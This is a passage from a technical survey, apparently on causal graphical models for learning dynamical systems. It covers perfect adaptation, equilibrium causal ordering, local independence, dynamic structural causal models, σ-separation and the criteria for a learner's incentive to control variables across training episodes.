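Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study this behaviour, called *perfect adaptation*, in which a variable responds to a lasting change in some input and then returns to its original value. In one of their examples, a bathtub has the tap running and the drain open. Widening the drain makes water leave faster at first. The water level and the pressure then fall until the outflow again equals the inflow, which the drain doesn't affect. The size of the drain therefore changes the final water level but not the final outflow.

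Their method uses Herbert Simon's *causal ordering algorithm*, which works out which equation determines which variable. In the thermometer example, the equilibrium equation $Y=0$ contains only $Y$, so it determines $Y$, leaving $Y=\theta+X$ to determine $\theta$. During training, the update equation determines $\theta$ and the error equation determines $Y$. Each equation depends on the other's result, so they form a loop, which $X$ feeds into. A variable adapts perfectly if there is a path to it from the input in the graph for the moving system but not in the equilibrium graph.

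Only half of this theorem is fully proved: if the equations have unique solutions, the absence of a path in the equilibrium graph rules out an effect at equilibrium. The other half assumes that a path in the other graph produces a temporary effect, which Blom and Mooij conjecture is true for almost all parameter values in a large class of systems. The theorem also requires the system to reach an equilibrium, so it does not apply to learners on a limit cycle.

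The test can miss cases too. A basic enzyme reaction adapts perfectly, but its graphs reveal this only after somebody rewrites the equations.

Perfect adaptation can hide an influence from anyone who examines only finished models. Thermometers with biases of 0 and 1 have the same error after long training. Only the learned correction shows that they differ, so an auditor who measures just performance would conclude that the bias never mattered.

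### Equilibrium and the order of interventions

In the limit, the thermometer's equations can be written as $Y=0$ and $\theta=Y-X$, with arrows from $Y$ and $X$ to $\theta$. Because $\theta$ has no arrow to $Y$ in this graph, setting $\theta$ to zero leaves the predicted error at zero. But if an engineer freezes the correction at zero and waits, the error is $0+X=1$. The predicted error therefore depends on whether one intervenes before or after deriving the equilibrium equations.

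The bathtub is an example of a kind of discrepancy that Denver Dash pointed out in 2005. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) traces it to how the equations are turned into a graph. The equation $Y=0$ comes from the update rule for the correction $\theta$, so freezing $\theta$ should delete that equation, but the graph treats it as the equation for $Y$. If we keep it labelled as the equation for $\theta$, freezing $\theta$ leaves only $Y=0+X$, which gives the right answer.

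Bongers and Mooij proved in 2018 that, with that labelling, the order doesn't matter for differential equations with random coefficients or inputs. The result requires that the equations have unique solutions and that those solutions settle. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) restates it.

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf had earlier derived causal models from deterministic differential equations in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013). They assume that the system is stable, meaning that it settles at the same equilibrium from any starting point, even when somebody holds some of its variables fixed. The thermometer fails this condition because its correction falls forever if somebody holds the error at 1, for instance by always reporting the same wrong reference value. Many learners have the same problem, because their updates stop only when the error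 signal is zero.

*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) shows that ordinary causal models can miss part of a system's equilibrium behaviour. It proposes *causal constraints models*, which always capture that behaviour if the system has a unique solution under every intervention. Blom and Mooij note that these models have no graph of their own, which is a serious drawback for finding graphical criteria.

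Sampling noise is a further obstacle. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) derives an exact equilibrium model for a linear system in discrete time, but the noise must take the same value at every step. A learner that draws new data for each update doesn't meet this condition, and with a constant step size it usually keeps fluctuating around the equilibrium.

### Local independence

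Another line of work avoids equilibria and studies what drives a process from one moment to the next. A process $B$ is *locally independent* of $A$ given $C$ if, once the past of $C$ is known, the past of $A$ doesn't help predict the immediate change in $B$. For events, this means predicting the rate at which they are about to occur. The relation need not be symmetric. *Graphical Models for Marked Point Processes based on Local Independence* (Didelez, 2007) introduced a matching separation rule, *δ-separation*.

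To test whether $B$ is locally independent of $A$, delete all arrows out of $B$, and then check whether $C$ blocks every remaining path between them. Take a recommender with the loop

$$\text{clicks}\to\text{updates}\to\text{posts}\to\text{clicks}.$$

To check whether updates affect clicks, we delete the arrow out of clicks. The posts block the only path left, so once we know which posts the user has seen, the model's updates don't help us predict clicks any better. To check whether clicks affect updates, we delete the arrow out of updates. The direct arrow from clicks to updates remains, and no set of other variables can block it.

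Didelez's soundness result is for event processes. It assumes that the known past includes the target's own past and that there are no hidden common causes. Mogensen and Hansen dropped both assumptions with a more general rule, *μ-separation*, in *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs* (2018). They also found that every directed graph has at least one time series whose local independences are exactly those the rule gives. This is completeness in the sense used for the incentive criteria, which requires only one suitable model for each graph.

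Local independence is useless for gradient flow. If a process changes smoothly, its own past determines how fast it is changing, so no other process can improve the prediction of that rate. The thermometer's correction is therefore locally independent of the error given the correction's own past, even though the error drives every change in the correction. Local independence becomes informative only when updates are noisy or come in separate steps.

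### One node for each trajectory

A time-indexed graph of a long training run is very large. *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Boeken and Mooij, 2024) instead uses one node for each variable's whole trajectory. Each node's equation takes trajectories as input and returns a trajectory whose value at any moment can't depend on the future. The graph can contain loops, because two processes can influence each other. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Boeken and Mooij, 2026) extends the theory to *stochastic differential equations*, which describe continuous change with random noise. It also corrects the earlier paper, which had assumed solutions more regular than these equations guarantee.

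The most useful theorem for designers is that if the graph has no directed path from $X$ to $Y$, no intervention on the trajectory of $X$ changes the distribution of $Y$'s trajectory. The theorem requires the equations to have essentially unique solutions, even after an intervention fixes some of the variables. They do, for example, if no variables in the same loop affect each other instantaneously, the rates of change grow at most in proportion to the variables, and small differences in the variables cause proportionally small differences in the rates.

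Exact softmax gradients with bounded payoffs satisfy both conditions on the rates. Squared-error training of a two-layer network doesn't, because its gradient contains products of three weights. Since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, the theorem may still hold for such a network, but someone would have to prove that solutions exist and are unique.

Loops also weaken the rule for conditional independence. In *σ-separation*, knowing the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path only if that variable has an arrow along the path to a neighbour outside its own loop. Boeken and Mooij illustrate this with three bacterial genes that suppress one another in a ring. One of the genes also controls a fluorescent marker, and knowing that gene's protein level throughout the experiment separates the marker from the rest of the ring. But under σ-separation no measurement separates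 two members of the ring. A learner's policy, decisions and data also form a loop, so σ-separation never finds independence among them.

Ordinary d-separation is valid even with loops if every variable has an independent source of noise and the noise is additive, meaning its strength doesn't depend on the state of the system. Learners that sample their own data typically violate the additivity condition, because the noise in their updates depends on their current policy.

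The same framework lets an analyst split a run into stretches of time, represent an intervention that lasts for only the first half of training, and look for paths from it to the second half. The theorems still apply if the noise sources have independent increments, meaning that the noise added in one stretch carries no information about the noise added in the next.

Keeping only a few snapshots can suggest an influence that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Two processes may be independent given the full course of a third but dependent given only snapshots of it. A variable may also adapt perfectly between two snapshots, so they show no trace of a real influence. A team that checks the thermometer's error only at $t=5$ sees 0.7% of the original disturbance.

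All of these soundness results have proofs, but completeness results are mostly missing. Boeken and Mooij show that a directed path from one process to another makes the first useful for predicting the second, but they assume *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the system corresponds to a separation in the graph. They note that faithfulness can fail.

| Work | Main assumptions | Soundness | Completeness |
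|---|---|---|---|
| Aghamov and colleagues | discrete variables, one repeated template | proved | open |
| González-Pérez | stable linear series; Gaussian noise for completeness | proved | proved for almost all weights |
| Blom and Mooij | unique solutions, and the system settles | proved at equilibrium | temporary effects assumed |
| Didelez | events, known past of the target, no hidden causes | proved | not needed for the result |
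| Mogensen and Hansen | the past of the target may be unknown, and causes may be hidden | proved for some noisy processes | one suitable series for every directed graph |
| Boeken and Mooij | essentially unique solutions over a finite time | proved | assumed |

### From dependence to incentives

Real training takes place in discrete steps, so the time-indexed graph is usually the best choice. It needs no conditions on rates of change or noise, and it extends the repaired test for value of control to training episodes that affect one another:

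> A variable $X$ can have retrained value of control at time $t$ only if the training-run diagram has a directed path from $X$, in some episode up to $t$, to the utility $U_t$.

The earlier argument with two matched training runs proves this too. Intervening on $X$ in every episode changes only descendants of $X$ in the training-run diagram, so if $U_t$ isn't one of them, the gain is zero. This holds for any learning rule, provided the diagram shows all the data the rule uses.

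This version also handles the case where the engineer trains the grade predictor to guess each applicant's favourite sport as a second task. Sport has no path to accuracy within an episode, but it does have one through the data and the next policy, so the test correctly allows value of control. But almost every variable that the learner records has such a path, so the test will rule out much less than the one-episode tests do.

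The theorems about processes don't determine which dependences count as incentives. Let the thermometer's utility be minus half the squared error, and let the correction start at zero. If the bias is 1, removing it before training raises utility by $e^{-2t}/2$, which is 0.068 at $t=1$ and about 0.00002 at $t=5$. The bias therefore has value of control at every finite time but none in the limit. If the bias is already 0, the equations and the graph are the same and the error depends on the bias just as strongly, but utility is at its maximum, so no intervention can raise it.

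A definition of incentive must also specify which nodes an intervention changes. A decision can respond to a frozen intervention only through a path from $X_t$ to $D_t$ within the episode, but a retrained intervention can also affect the decision through earlier data and policies. For instrumental control, the definition must specify whether the decision's effect on later episodes counts, because short-sighted and far-sighted learners differ on this point.

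Completeness is harder to prove for incentives than for dependence, because the proof requires a model in which the dependence persists when the learner applies its update rule repeatedly and also produces the required response or gain in utility.
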